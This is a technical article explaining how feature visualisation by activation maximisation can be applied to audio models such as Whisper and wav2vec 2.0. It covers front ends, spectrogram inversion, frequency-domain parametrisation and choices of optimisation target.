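# Feature visualisation for audio models: synthesising sounds that show what a network responds to

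## What feature visualisation is and how audio models take in sound

Feature visualisation is a technique for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, uses an optimiser to build an input that strongly activates it, and inspects the result. Researchers developed the technique on image networks, where the input is a picture they can look at. They can also apply it to networks that label sounds, transcribe speech or answer spoken questions. The input is then a sound, or a set of numbers computed from one, and the researcher has to listen to the result.

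Each layer of a neural network uses weights learned in training to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Researchers usually study a unit, which is one neuron or one channel of a layer (the same detector repeated at every position), and express its activation as a single number. A feature is any property of the input that raises that number, such as a curved edge or the hiss of an "s".

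### Activation maximisation

The optimisation inside feature visualisation goes by the name of activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced. They looked for the input, among all inputs of a given overall size, at which the unit's activation is highest:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the input written out as a list of numbers, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit with the network's weights held fixed, and ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the length of x as a vector. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, state the problem without the size condition. For a deep network nobody can solve it directly, so the optimiser climbs towards a solution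 in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The gradient ∂a/∂x has one entry for each number in the input, which gives how fast the activation changes as that number increases. The step size ε is a small constant that the researcher finds by trial and error.

In each iteration, the program passes the current input, initially random noise, forward through the network and records the unit's activation. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the input. The program adds ε times this gradient to the input, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and repeats the process. Training also uses backpropagation, but to update the weights instead of the input.

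The arithmetic is easy to follow for a unit with two inputs. If its weights are 3 and 4, its activation is a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. At the starting point (0.1, 0.2) the activation is 1.1. The gradient is (3, 4), so a step with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.4, 0.6), where the activation is 3.6. Further steps would increase the activation without limit simply by making the inputs larger, which is why Erhan and colleagues rescaled the input after every step to the average size of the examples in their dataset. If the input must keep length 1, the steps lead to (0.6, 0.8), a scaled copy of the unit's weights.

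In deeper layers the gradient changes as the input changes, and gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues tested for this by starting from nine random inputs per unit, in small networks they had trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. They were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues later reported the same tendency and consider it a weakness, because a unit may respond to several quite different things and the optimiser keeps returning one of them. The optimisation stops when the activation levels off or passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps (Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000). The result is often close to noise, so most published methods add a constraint that keeps the search near realistic inputs.

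### The work on images

The idea of looking for the stimulus that a cell responds to most strongly comes from neuroscience. Nguyen and colleagues trace it to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. They had to try stimuli one after another, whereas a researcher studying an artificial network can use the gradient to work out how to change the input to strengthen the response.

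The method became widely known in June 2015, when *Inceptionism*, by three Google employees (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), showed an image of a banana generated from random noise. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so that faint bird shapes in a cloud became detailed birds. Two weeks later they announced the code in *DeepDream* (2015), and people began using that name for the pictures. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) then grouped the techniques from earlier papers into families and applied them to every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. More recently, Zhu and Cangelosi applied the method to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate all the patches to one another. Their transformer produced vaguer pictures, with less definite outlines, than the convolutional networks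 they compared it with. Most large audio models today also contain transformers, but a result on pictures is only weak evidence about them.

Synthesising an input helps show which features raise a unit's activation, whereas the dataset examples that activate the unit most show only what accompanies a high activation. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, Nguyen and colleagues point out, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. An optimiser starting from noise adds a branch only if the branch raises the activation. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised dumbbells, the images also contained a muscular arm, and they guessed that the training pictures had seldom or never shown a dumbbell without an arm. Photographs of weightlifters would not have shown whether the arm mattered to the network. The synthesised arm is good evidence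 that it did, because the constraint they describe, that neighbouring pixels should be correlated as in natural pictures, is much too weak to produce an arm. Such evidence is never perfect, because some of the starting noise survives wherever the gradient is small, and a stronger constraint adds content of its own.

### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Each measurement is a sample, the number of samples per second is the sampling rate, and the ordered list of samples is the waveform. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which takes in sound in 30-second segments at 16,000 samples a second, or 480,000 numbers per segment. Sampling can capture frequencies up to half the sampling rate, here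 8,000 Hz, which is enough for intelligible speech but loses the highest frequencies of a cymbal crash.

The simplest sound is a pure tone, a sine wave. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, which people hear as pitch, and its amplitude is the height of the wave, which they hear as loudness. Its phase is the point in the cycle that the wave has reached at a given moment. Shifting a steady tone by half a cycle flips the sign of every sample, but a listener hears no difference. Phase matters when tones combine. Two tones with the same frequency and amplitude reinforce each other when they are in step and cancel when they are half a cycle apart. A sharp click and a stretch of steady hiss can contain the same frequencies in the same amounts and differ only in the phases of those frequencies.

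The Fourier transform rewrites a stretch of waveform as a sum of sine waves, giving an amplitude and a phase for each frequency. Over a whole recording that would blur all the events together, so audio engineers use the short-time Fourier transform, which treats one brief window after another:

X(m, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−2πikn/N)

In this formula, m numbers the windows and k the frequencies, N is the number of samples in a window, H is the distance between the starts of consecutive windows, and w(n) fades each window in and out at its edges. Each X(m, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of frequency k in window m, and its angle is the phase. A spectrogram shows only the magnitudes, with time running across and frequency running up.

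Radford and colleagues use windows of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds. At Whisper's sampling rate, that is 400 samples per window and a step of 160, and a transform of that length gives 201 frequencies, 40 Hz apart. People distinguish low pitches far better than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. One common version converts a frequency f to 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels, so the step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers about 15. A mel spectrogram adds up the energy in bands of roughly equal width in mels, which are narrow in hertz at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Most models then take the logarithm. The original Whisper has 80 bands, and the later large-v3 version has 128, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). With 80 bands, thirty seconds of sound becomes about 3,000 time steps of 80 numbers, or 240,000 numbers in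 all.

This fixed computation between the waveform and the network is the model's front end, and it cannot be exactly reversed. It discards the phase and the fine frequency detail within each band, so many different waveforms produce the same mel spectrogram. Turning a mel spectrogram back into sound requires a vocoder, which is a program or a second network that fills in plausible values for what is missing.

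### The models

Spectrogram classifiers treat the grid as a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "rain". The Audio Spectrogram Transformer of *AST* (2021) computes 128 log-mel values every 10 milliseconds, cuts the grid into overlapping squares of 16 by 16 and passes them to a transformer. By the paper's formula, ten seconds of sound give 1,188 squares. *U-PAST* (2026) builds on the same design to clean up noisy speech. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) took a vision transformer that already classified photographs, trained it further on spectrograms of everyday sounds, and reached 88% accuracy. They then computed the gradient of one layer's activations with respect to the spectrogram of a real recording, to find the moments and frequencies that layer was most sensitive to. Activation maximisation needs the same kind of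 gradient, but uses it to change the input repeatedly and so produce a new one.

wav2vec 2.0 has no spectrogram at all. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, fed it the raw waveform, changed only in average level and scale. Seven convolutional blocks reduce the samples to one vector about every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer relates these vectors across the whole utterance. The model learns from speech without transcripts: training hides about half of the time steps, and the network has to pick the right content for each gap out of a set of decoys. Since nothing discards phase before the first layer, a gradient on the input is already a gradient on sound. There is a catch for anyone who wants to listen, however. A unit at the end of the convolutional blocks depends on only 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, and a sound that short is little more than a click.

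Whisper's encoder turns a log-mel spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder generates a transcript from them. Radford and colleagues trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet.

An audio-language model is a language model that also takes in sound. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A speech encoder, often Whisper's, turns the sound into vectors, and a small projector converts them to the format of the language model's word vectors before they enter the language model. Some developers train their own encoder. The one described in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) has about 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 20 million hours of audio and produces 12.5 vectors a second. For the successor model, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 40 million hours and 6.25 vectors a second,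 so each vector covers 160 milliseconds, about the length of a short syllable.

Future audio models may not need an encoder. Fan and colleagues removed the encoder's main blocks and fed lightly processed mel spectrograms almost directly into the language model. On a set of public English tests, their system got 7.12% of words wrong, against 5.61% for a version that kept its pretrained encoder. On the company's own test recordings, the gap shrank when they trained on ten times as much data. They note that Google's Gemma 4 12B, announced in June 2026, also has no audio encoder. Fan and colleagues' system still uses mel spectrograms, so it still loses phase.

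### Listening instead of looking

Erhan and colleagues noted that feature visualisation relies on the network's input being something that can be displayed and that means something to a person who sees it. Image researchers have rarely needed to think about this assumption since, because anyone can see fur in a picture optimised for a dog-fur unit. A waveform on a screen, however, is a jagged band. A spectrogram is a pattern of stripes and smudges, and although a trained phonetician can recover some words from it, most people can't recover anything.

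A spectrogram's resemblance to a photograph is also misleading, because its axes measure different things. Both axes of a photograph are distances, so a dog moved up or to the right is still a dog. The axes of a spectrogram are time and frequency, so moving a shape to the right makes the same sound occur later, but moving it up makes it a different sound. Sounds also add together and can occupy the same cells of the grid, whereas objects in a photograph hide one another.

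The result therefore has to be converted back into sound, which can introduce distortions. Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, applied the formula and update above to a network that recognises 35 spoken commands from mel spectrograms. To turn the results into audio, they used WaveNet, a neural vocoder that others had trained on different speech recordings. Human raters scored the clarity of the results from one to five, but the vocoder alone limited the best attainable score to around four. A listener who hears something odd in such a sample cannot immediately tell whether the classifier or the vocoder caused it.

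*Listen to Interpret* (2022) had less encouraging results when it applied activation maximisation to log-mel spectrograms of noisy recordings. It started from a weakened copy of each recording, then estimated a waveform from the result to check whether it was worth listening to. The paper concluded that the procedure would have to become much more effective before it could give understandable explanations in sound.

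*Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (2016) introduced "auralisation", an extension of visualisation in which researchers listen to the features that a music network has learned. In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019), Mishra, Stoller and colleagues worked on a detector of singing voices and cited two earlier attempts at activation maximisation on audio classifiers. The literature on images was by then much larger.

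Even with a perfect conversion, listening to the results would take a long time. Nine pictures on a page can be looked over in a few seconds, but sounds have to be heard one by one. The encoder of Whisper's largest version has 32 layers, each 1,280 numbers wide. Listening to one three-second sound for each number would take more than an hour per layer and about 34 hours for the whole encoder, without repeats or pauses. Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2019), in *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, avoided listening by comparing a network's activations with measurements that music researchers already understand. This is quicker, but it can only find features that someone has already devised a way to measure.

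## What to adjust: waveform, frequency coefficients or spectrogram

Gradient ascent usually adjusts the samples of the waveform, the coefficients of a Fourier transform from which the program computes a waveform at each step, or the values of the spectrogram that the network receives. If it adjusts samples or coefficients, a listener hears exactly the sound that activated the unit. A spectrogram has to be converted to a waveform first, and the resulting sound may activate the unit much less than the spectrogram did. The choice also affects which sounds the search reaches first, even when the best possible sound is the same.

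### Adjusting the waveform

In a network such as wav2vec 2.0, which takes in samples directly, backpropagation already ends at the waveform. Most other models have a front end, and the gradient has to pass through that as well. If s is the spectrogram that the front end computes from the waveform x, and J is the matrix of derivatives of every spectrogram value with respect to every sample, the chain rule gives

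∂a/∂x = Jᵀ · ∂a/∂s

Backpropagation through the network gives ∂a/∂s, the change to the spectrogram that would raise the activation fastest. Multiplying by Jᵀ converts this into a change to the samples.

Gradients can pass through the front end only if every step of it is differentiable, as Herrmann points out in *Immersions*. His system generates sounds from a music network and shows the network's activations at the same time. Its front end is a constant-Q transform, a relative of the spectrogram with bands evenly spaced in musical pitch, which he built as a convolutional layer with fixed weights so that gradients could pass through it. Front-end code written with an ordinary numerical library gives the right values but no gradients, so a researcher has to rewrite it in a framework that computes derivatives. Whisper's published code already uses such a framework.

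Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion*, did this for the usual front end of a speech recogniser. They wrote it as six steps:

1. Cut the waveform into the same short, overlapping windows as Whisper's front end and fade each one at its edges.
2. Multiply each window by a matrix of complex numbers, which computes its Fourier transform.
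3. Take the magnitude of each result as √(0.001 + re² + im²), where re and im are its real and imaginary parts.
4. Multiply by another matrix, which adds up the magnitudes in 80 bands.
5. Take the logarithm.
6. Add the rate at which each band changes over time, and the rate at which that rate changes, using a convolution.

The windowing, the matrix multiplications and the rates of change are all linear, so passing the gradient back through them only requires multiplying it by fixed numbers. The magnitude is not linear, and without the added constant its graph has a sharp point at zero, where the slope is undefined. The constant rounds off this point and keeps the magnitude above about 0.03, so its logarithm is always defined.

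Chorowski and colleagues didn't maximise single units. They trained a convolutional speech recogniser and then searched for waveforms that reproduced some property of its activations on recorded speech. In one experiment the property was a set of correlations between channels, averaged over time:

G_ijkl = (1/T) · Σₜ C_tik · C_tjl

Here C_tik is the activation of channel k at time t and frequency position i, and T is the number of time steps. The average records which channels tend to be active together, and at which frequencies, but not when. Methods for image textures average over both image dimensions. Chorowski and colleagues averaged over time alone, because a sound texture stays the same over time but differs across frequencies.

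Matching these correlations in the first layer only produced a sound with the pitch and harmonics of the original speaker but little structure in time. Including deeper layers produced babble with audible word boundaries but no intelligible words. The correlations carried information about the voice. A simple classifier that compared them identified which of 30 speakers was talking with close to 95% accuracy using the lower layers, compared with 65% using the same statistics of the front end's output.

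They also tried to rebuild whole utterances from the activations of one layer. Speech rebuilt from the early layers was intelligible and the speaker recognisable, but with the last fully connected layers the words were hard to make out and the speaker was no longer recognisable. For those last layers they had to add a penalty that kept the energy of each window close to the original. They suspected that the deep layers had become partly insensitive to loudness, since the network gave the same "no letter here" output for silence and for white noise at various levels. If the network does not respond to some property of a sound, a search over waveforms leaves that property at its starting value, and a listener can easily mistake it for part of the feature.

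These experiments are good evidence that gradients passed back through a mel front end can produce recognisable speech. They are weaker evidence for activation maximisation, which optimises a single number instead of matching detailed statistics taken from real speech. Chorowski and colleagues mention that Roberts and colleagues had earlier tried activation maximisation on a network trained on raw waveforms. The resulting sounds were noisy, which Roberts and colleagues blamed on the quality of the network's filters.

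### Where the gradient vanishes

Some front ends are differentiable almost everywhere and still block the search. The singing detector in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* receives log(max(e, 10⁻⁷)), where e is the value of one mel band in one window. The floor of 10⁻⁷ prevents taking the logarithm of zero, but the slope is zero below it and 1/e above it. A band at 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ therefore gets no gradient, while a band at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ has a slope of about nine million.

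If the search starts from digital silence, every band is below the floor, the gradient is zero everywhere, and the waveform never changes. The same can happen in the silent parts of a clip. The rounded magnitude of Chorowski and colleagues has no hard floor, but its gradient is also zero at exact silence. Its slope with respect to the real part is re/√(0.001 + re² + im²), which is zero when both parts are zero because the magnitude is at its minimum there.

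Very faint noise is enough to avoid this. Whisper's front end has a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ on the energy in each band. By a rough calculation from its window and filters, white noise exceeds that floor once a typical sample reaches about five millionths of full scale, which is less than the smallest step in a 16-bit recording.

Whisper has a second limit, which depends on the sound. After taking the base-10 logarithm of the energies, the front end subtracts 8 from the largest value in the 30-second segment and raises any lower values to that level. The documentation page *log mel spectrogram* describes this as a dynamic range of 80 decibels, which corresponds to a ratio of 10,000 in amplitude. If the loudest cell has a log energy of 0, cells at −9 and −12 both become −8, so small changes to either don't affect the network's input.

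The gradient for those cells passes to the loudest cell, because each raised value equals the maximum minus 8. Suppose a researcher optimises a three-second sound and pads it with silence to the 30 seconds that Whisper expects. The padding covers about 2,700 time steps of 80 bands, or 216,000 values, and at ordinary listening levels all of them are raised to the limit. The loudest cell then receives its own gradient plus the sum of the gradients for those 216,000 values. As a result, the optimiser may make that moment of the sound louder or quieter mainly because of its effect on the padding.

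A researcher can avoid this by replacing the limits during the search with a smooth function such as log(e + 10⁻¹⁰), which has a positive slope at every energy. The finished sound should then go through the original front end, because the activation that matters is the unmodified model's.

### Adjusting the spectrogram

If the optimiser changes the spectrogram directly, the gradient stops at the network's input and the search doesn't use the front end. This method is the easiest to program and avoids both problems with silence, but the resulting spectrogram is difficult to convert to sound.

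The singing detector works at 22,050 samples a second, with a new window every 315 samples and 80 mel bands per window. One second of sound therefore gives 22,050 / 315 = 70 windows and 70 × 80 = 5,600 values. Recovering the waveform means finding 22,050 samples from those 5,600 values, or about four unknowns for every known value. For almost any waveform, the samples can change slightly in at least 22,050 − 5,600 = 16,450 independent directions without changing the mel spectrogram, to a first approximation.

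The same count matters for a search over waveforms, because the gradient is zero along all of those directions. This is easy to hear with the singing detector, whose bands end at 8,000 Hz although its sampling rate allows frequencies up to 11,025 Hz. If the search starts from white noise, the gradient barely changes the noise between 8,000 and 11,025 Hz, which remains in the result as a hiss that has no effect on the network. A researcher can filter it out before or after the search without changing the activation much.

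Conversely, some spectrograms don't correspond to any waveform. The singing detector's windows are 1,024 samples long and start 315 samples apart, so neighbouring windows share 709 samples. The windows just before and after a given window together cover all of its samples, so if both are completely silent, it must be silent too. An optimiser that treats the spectrogram as a picture can still put a bright column between two dark ones.

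While designing their front end, Chorowski and colleagues found that some of the lowest mel bands were always zero. With 80 bands and 256 frequencies, these bands were too narrow to contain any frequency. They switched to a scale that copies the frequencies below 1,000 Hz unchanged. On the original scale, a search over spectrograms could have raised an empty band above zero, which is also something no sound can do.

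### Turning a spectrogram back into sound

The classic way to recover missing phase is an algorithm that Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published in 1984. The program starts with the magnitudes S of a short-time Fourier transform and gives them random phases. It converts the result to a waveform by overlapping and adding the windows, and then computes the transform of that waveform. Because the windows overlap, the new magnitudes differ from S. The program keeps the new phases, puts back the magnitudes S, and repeats:

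x ← inverse STFT( S · e^(i · phase of STFT(x)) )

The mismatch between the two sets of magnitudes never grows from one round to the next, but it may settle well above zero. Listeners often hear the remaining error as a metallic or watery sound. If the spectrogram fits no waveform, the mismatch can't reach zero. A mel spectrogram needs an extra step first, to estimate the magnitude at every frequency from the mel bands. For the singing detector, that means estimating 513 magnitudes from 80 values in each window.

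*Audio Style Transfer* (2017) reports experiments with both spectrogram and waveform optimisation. The task was to give one recording the texture of another, for example by adding the sound of a cat licking milk to a piano piece. For VGG-19, an image classifier, the optimiser changed a spectrogram and the Griffin-Lim algorithm supplied the phase. For SoundNet, a network trained on the sound of unlabelled videos, the optimiser changed the waveform. The VGG-19 results were extremely noisy, and the SoundNet results were better but still contained a lot of noise. This isn't a fair test of the two methods, because one network was trained on images and the other on sound. Starting from a recording worked much better than starting from noise. That suits style transfer, where the recording's structure should survive, but in feature visualisation it would add content that may be unrelated to the unit.

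Another solution is to borrow the phase from a recording. Choi, Fazekas and colleagues described this in a 2015 conference abstract, *Auralisation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They pass a piece of music through a network that classifies songs as ballad, dance or hip-hop, then send the activations of one learned feature backwards through the layers. This gives a spectrogram of the parts of the music that the feature responded to. They combine its magnitudes with the phases of the original recording and invert the transform. The method doesn't use gradient ascent. Engineers also reuse the original phases when they separate the instruments in a recording.

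Choi and colleagues recommend an ordinary short-time Fourier transform as the network's input because it is easy to invert. They use 11,025 samples a second and windows of 512 samples that overlap by half, which gives about 43 windows of 257 magnitudes, or roughly 11,000 values, per second. That is about one value per sample, so the magnitudes leave out much less information than a mel spectrogram does, which makes them easier to invert.

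The results were easiest to understand in the early layers. With a Bach prelude as input, one feature in the first layer left mainly the beginnings of the notes. The longer paper, *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, reports that a feature in the third layer isolated the kick drum with very good sound quality. It could describe the features in the fifth and last convolutional layer only as textures, and neither listening nor looking at the spectrograms helped much. One of these features didn't respond at all to the only hip-hop track among the four pieces tested.

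Borrowed phases work well here because the sound is a filtered version of the recording they came from. A spectrogram optimised from noise has no recording to borrow phases from. If the optimisation starts from a recording instead, its phases fit less well as the spectrogram moves away from it. The phases also carry details such as the exact timing of a drum hit, so the listener may hear traces of the recording that aren't in the optimised spectrogram.

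Neural vocoders, such as the WaveNet that Soomro and colleagues used, are trained on recordings of real sounds to produce the waveform that matches a given spectrogram. A vocoder's output usually sounds much better than the Griffin-Lim algorithm's for the kind of sound it was trained on, but an optimised spectrogram may be unlike anything in the training set.

A vocoder trained only on speech has learned to produce only speech. Suppose a unit in a classifier of everyday sounds responds to steady bands of energy around 500 and 1,500 Hz, such as a machine might make. These are also close to the resonances of a neutral vowel, like the "a" in "about". The vocoder is likely to add the regular pulses of a human voice, and the listener would reasonably conclude that the unit detects voices. This is an inference from how vocoders learn, not an experimental result. Researchers can easily check for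 the problem by converting the same spectrogram with the Griffin-Lim algorithm and listening for the voice. They can also pass the finished waveform back through the front end and the network. If the activation has dropped sharply, the listener is no longer hearing what activated the unit.

Chorowski and colleagues tried both kinds of search and found that combining them worked best. They first optimised a full-frequency spectrogram, then converted it to a waveform with the Griffin-Lim algorithm and optimised that waveform directly. The waveform search can correct errors from the conversion, and the final sound is one the network has actually received. The procedure was slow, needing several thousand gradient steps. The quality also remained fairly low, and they could hear phase artefacts from the fourth convolutional layer upwards.

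### Adjusting frequency coefficients

The optimiser can also adjust the coefficients of a single Fourier transform of the whole clip. At each step, the program applies the inverse transform, passes the resulting waveform through the front end and the network, and sends the gradient back to the coefficients. Each complex coefficient already includes a phase, so there is no need to recover it separately.

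For plain gradient ascent, changing to frequency coefficients makes no difference by itself. The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, is a rotation of the space of waveforms, and the steepest direction is the same before and after a rotation. The difference comes from scaling each coefficient by its frequency. Let c_f be the coefficient of frequency f in the sound, and let the optimiser adjust a different number z_f, with

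c_f = z_f / f

By the chain rule, the gradient for z_f is the gradient for c_f divided by f:

∂a/∂z_f = (1/f) · ∂a/∂c_f

One step changes z_f by ε times this amount. To find the change in the sound, the program divides by f again:

Δc_f = Δz_f / f = ε · (1/f²) · ∂a/∂c_f

The factor 1/f applies twice, first when the gradient passes back to z_f and again when the change in z_f passes forward to the sound. If the activation is equally sensitive to 100 Hz and 4,000 Hz, one step changes the 100 Hz component (4,000/100)² = 1,600 times as much as the 4,000 Hz component.

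Many researchers use the optimiser Adam instead of plain gradient steps. Adam divides the step for each number by a running average of the size of that number's recent gradients, which cancels the factor of 1/f from the backward pass. The factor from the forward pass remains, so the advantage of the lower frequency falls from about 64 decibels with plain steps to about 32, a ratio of about 40. Two experiments that both report "1/f scaling" can therefore differ considerably if they use different optimisers.

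The scaling doesn't rule out any sound except at zero frequency, where the program has to replace 1/f with a finite number. As *Feature Visualization* explains for images, this kind of rescaling leaves the optima where they are, but changes which direction is steepest, how fast the search moves in each direction, and which local optimum it reaches. Low frequencies take shape first, and high ones build up only if the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction. Zhu and Cangelosi still use the approach for images, starting from random values in the Fourier domain. For audio, *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) applied 1/f scaling to wav2vec 2.0.

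1/f may not be the right factor for sound. *Feature Visualization* advises scaling the frequencies so that they all have equal energy, and 1/f does this approximately for natural photographs, whose energy falls steeply at finer detail. Sounds vary much more. Most of the energy of an "s" lies above about 4,000 Hz, but with 1/f scaling and plain gradient steps, a component at 6,000 Hz changes 3,600 times less than one at 100 Hz. A component at 50 Hz, which people hear poorly, changes four times as much as the one at 100 Hz. A search for a sound that activates an "s" detector could therefore run out of steps having produced only rumble. Following the equal-energy principle, it would be better to replace 1/f with the measured average spectrum of recordings like those the model was trained on.

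Scaling of this kind doesn't help much with timing, because each coefficient affects the whole clip. To make a single click, the optimiser has to adjust thousands of coefficients so that their waves line up at one moment.

### Fixing the magnitudes and searching over phase

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, go further than scaling. They found that images optimised for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than natural images, even when the search favoured low frequencies. Their method, MACO, takes control of the magnitudes away from the optimiser altogether. It writes each coefficient as a magnitude r and a phase φ, fixes every r at its average over a large set of natural images, and searches over the phases alone:

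φ* = arg max E[ a( τ( F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) ) ) ) ]

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, τ is a random crop with added noise, and E is the average over these random changes. The search adjusts half as many numbers, and the researcher has no penalty strength to tune. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments in which people recognise objects mainly from an image's phases and much less from its magnitudes.

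MACO was developed for image classifiers, so the following points about sound are inferences. The idea makes some sense with one Fourier transform over a whole clip. A click and a steady hiss can differ only in phase, so the search could still place events in time. Fixed magnitudes also fix the total energy, so the optimiser can't raise the activation just by making the clip louder.

But they also fix the energy at every frequency, which is a severe restriction for a sound with a definite pitch. For example, a unit might respond to a long, pure whistle at 2,000 Hz, which has nearly all its energy at that frequency. Under MACO, 2,000 Hz gets only its average share of the energy, and all the other frequencies must appear somewhere in the clip. The optimiser could gather the energy near 2,000 Hz into a short burst and spread the rest around it, so the listener would hear a chirp in noise. A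 held vowel has a similar problem because its energy lies at multiples of the voice's pitch, and averaging over many speakers smooths those peaks away. Averaging over a narrower set of recordings, such as whistles, would help with the whistle, but the result would then partly reflect the researcher's choice of recordings.

Applying the same idea to a short-time Fourier transform, by fixing its magnitudes and adjusting only the phases, would achieve very little for most current models. A mel front end passes almost exactly these magnitudes to the network, so the network's input would hardly change. The phases could affect it only where they disagree between overlapping windows, so that the windows partly cancel when the program adds them together.

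## What to maximise: units, moments in time and directions

The optimiser maximises a single number, but an audio model computes a vector of activations at every time step. The researcher therefore has to choose a unit, and either choose a time step or decide how to combine several. In the formulas below, h_tk(x) is the activation of unit k at time step t for the input sound x, h_t(x) is the whole vector at that step, and T is the number of steps.

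| Target | Formula | Sound to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at one time step | h_tk(x) | A brief event, such as a click or a consonant |
| One channel averaged over time | (1/T) · Σₜ h_tk(x) | A steady or repeating texture |
| The score of class c | z_c(x) | A typical example of the class, such as a bark |
| A whole layer | Σₜ Σₖ h_tk(x)² | An exaggerated version of the starting sound |
| A direction v | v · h_t(x) | An event with a property that several units represent together |

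*Feature Visualization* describes all five targets for images and uses the channel target for most of its pictures. Researchers have tried few of these targets on audio, so the expected sounds are largely inferences from the formulas.

### Class scores and whole layers

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σⱼ e^(z_j)

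Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a clip the logits 2 for "dog", 1 for "rain" and 0 for "siren". The probability of "dog" is 67%. If the optimiser lowers the other two logits by 3 each, the probability rises to 98%, although the logit for "dog" is still 2. This is the usual explanation for why maximising logits gives better pictures than maximising probabilities. *Feature Visualization* confirms the difference in quality but adds that the conversion to probabilities may simply be hard to optimise through.

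A speech recogniser produces scores at every time step. Baevski and colleagues turned wav2vec 2.0 into a recogniser by adding an output layer that scores each character and the boundary between words. A researcher can therefore maximise the score for "s" at one moment, or the sum of the scores for several letters at successive moments to obtain a word.

DeepDream uses the whole-layer target. Its gradient is 2 · Σₜ Σₖ h_tk · ∂h_tk/∂x, so each unit influences the search in proportion to its current activation. Faint speech in a recording of traffic might therefore become clearer.

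Maximising the sum of squared activations works badly on some transformers. In the default configuration of Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2*, a widely used implementation, each transformer block ends with layer normalisation. This rescales the 768 numbers at each time step to mean 0 and variance 1, so their squares add up to 768 whatever the sound is. A learned scaling afterwards lets the total vary, but the optimiser would mostly exploit that scaling. It makes more sense to use the activations from before the normalisation.

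### How much of the clip affects a unit

The convolutional part of wav2vec 2.0 has seven blocks. Each block combines a number of consecutive inputs (its kernel width), then moves along by its stride. Baevski and colleagues give the kernel widths as 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the strides as 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Multiplying the strides gives 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples between outputs of the last block, or 20 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second.

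The number of samples that affect one output, its receptive field, grows from block to block:

Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ + (kᵢ − 1) · Sᵢ₋₁

Here kᵢ is the kernel width of block i, Sᵢ₋₁ is the product of all earlier strides, and R₀ = S₀ = 1. The first block covers 10 samples. The second combines three of the first block's outputs, which start 5 samples apart, so it covers 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. The remaining blocks cover 40, 80, 160, 240 and 400 samples, the last of which is 25 milliseconds. The windows of neighbouring final outputs overlap by 80 samples. One second of sound fits 49 complete windows, so Baevski and colleagues give the output rate as 49 per second, not 50.

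If the target is one unit at one step of the last convolutional block, nearly all of the gradient falls on the 400 samples that step covers, and the rest of the clip stays close to the starting noise. The rest still receives a little gradient because the model normalises either the waveform or the first block's output over the whole clip, so making everything else quieter makes the 400 samples relatively louder. The result is unlikely to be a recognisable speech sound. Meta AI describes the speech units the model learns from these outputs as shorter than phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another.

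Maximising the channel's average over time gives a longer sound but may add a pitch. The network repeats the same calculation every 320 samples, so a waveform that strongly activates the channel in one window can do so in every window if it repeats at that interval. A listener would hear these 50 repetitions a second as a low buzz, which would come from the network's stride and be much the same for every unit.

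The transformer removes the limit of 25 milliseconds. Before the first transformer block, a convolution with a kernel width of 128 adds information about position, which extends the receptive field to 127 × 320 + 400 = 41,040 samples, or about 2.6 seconds. Attention then extends it to the whole clip. In simplified form, an attention layer computes

h′ₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ · V hₛ

where V is a matrix of learned weights and the αₜₛ are positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer computes αₜₛ by comparing the vectors at steps t and s, so a step in the fifth second of a clip can contribute strongly to the output for the first second.

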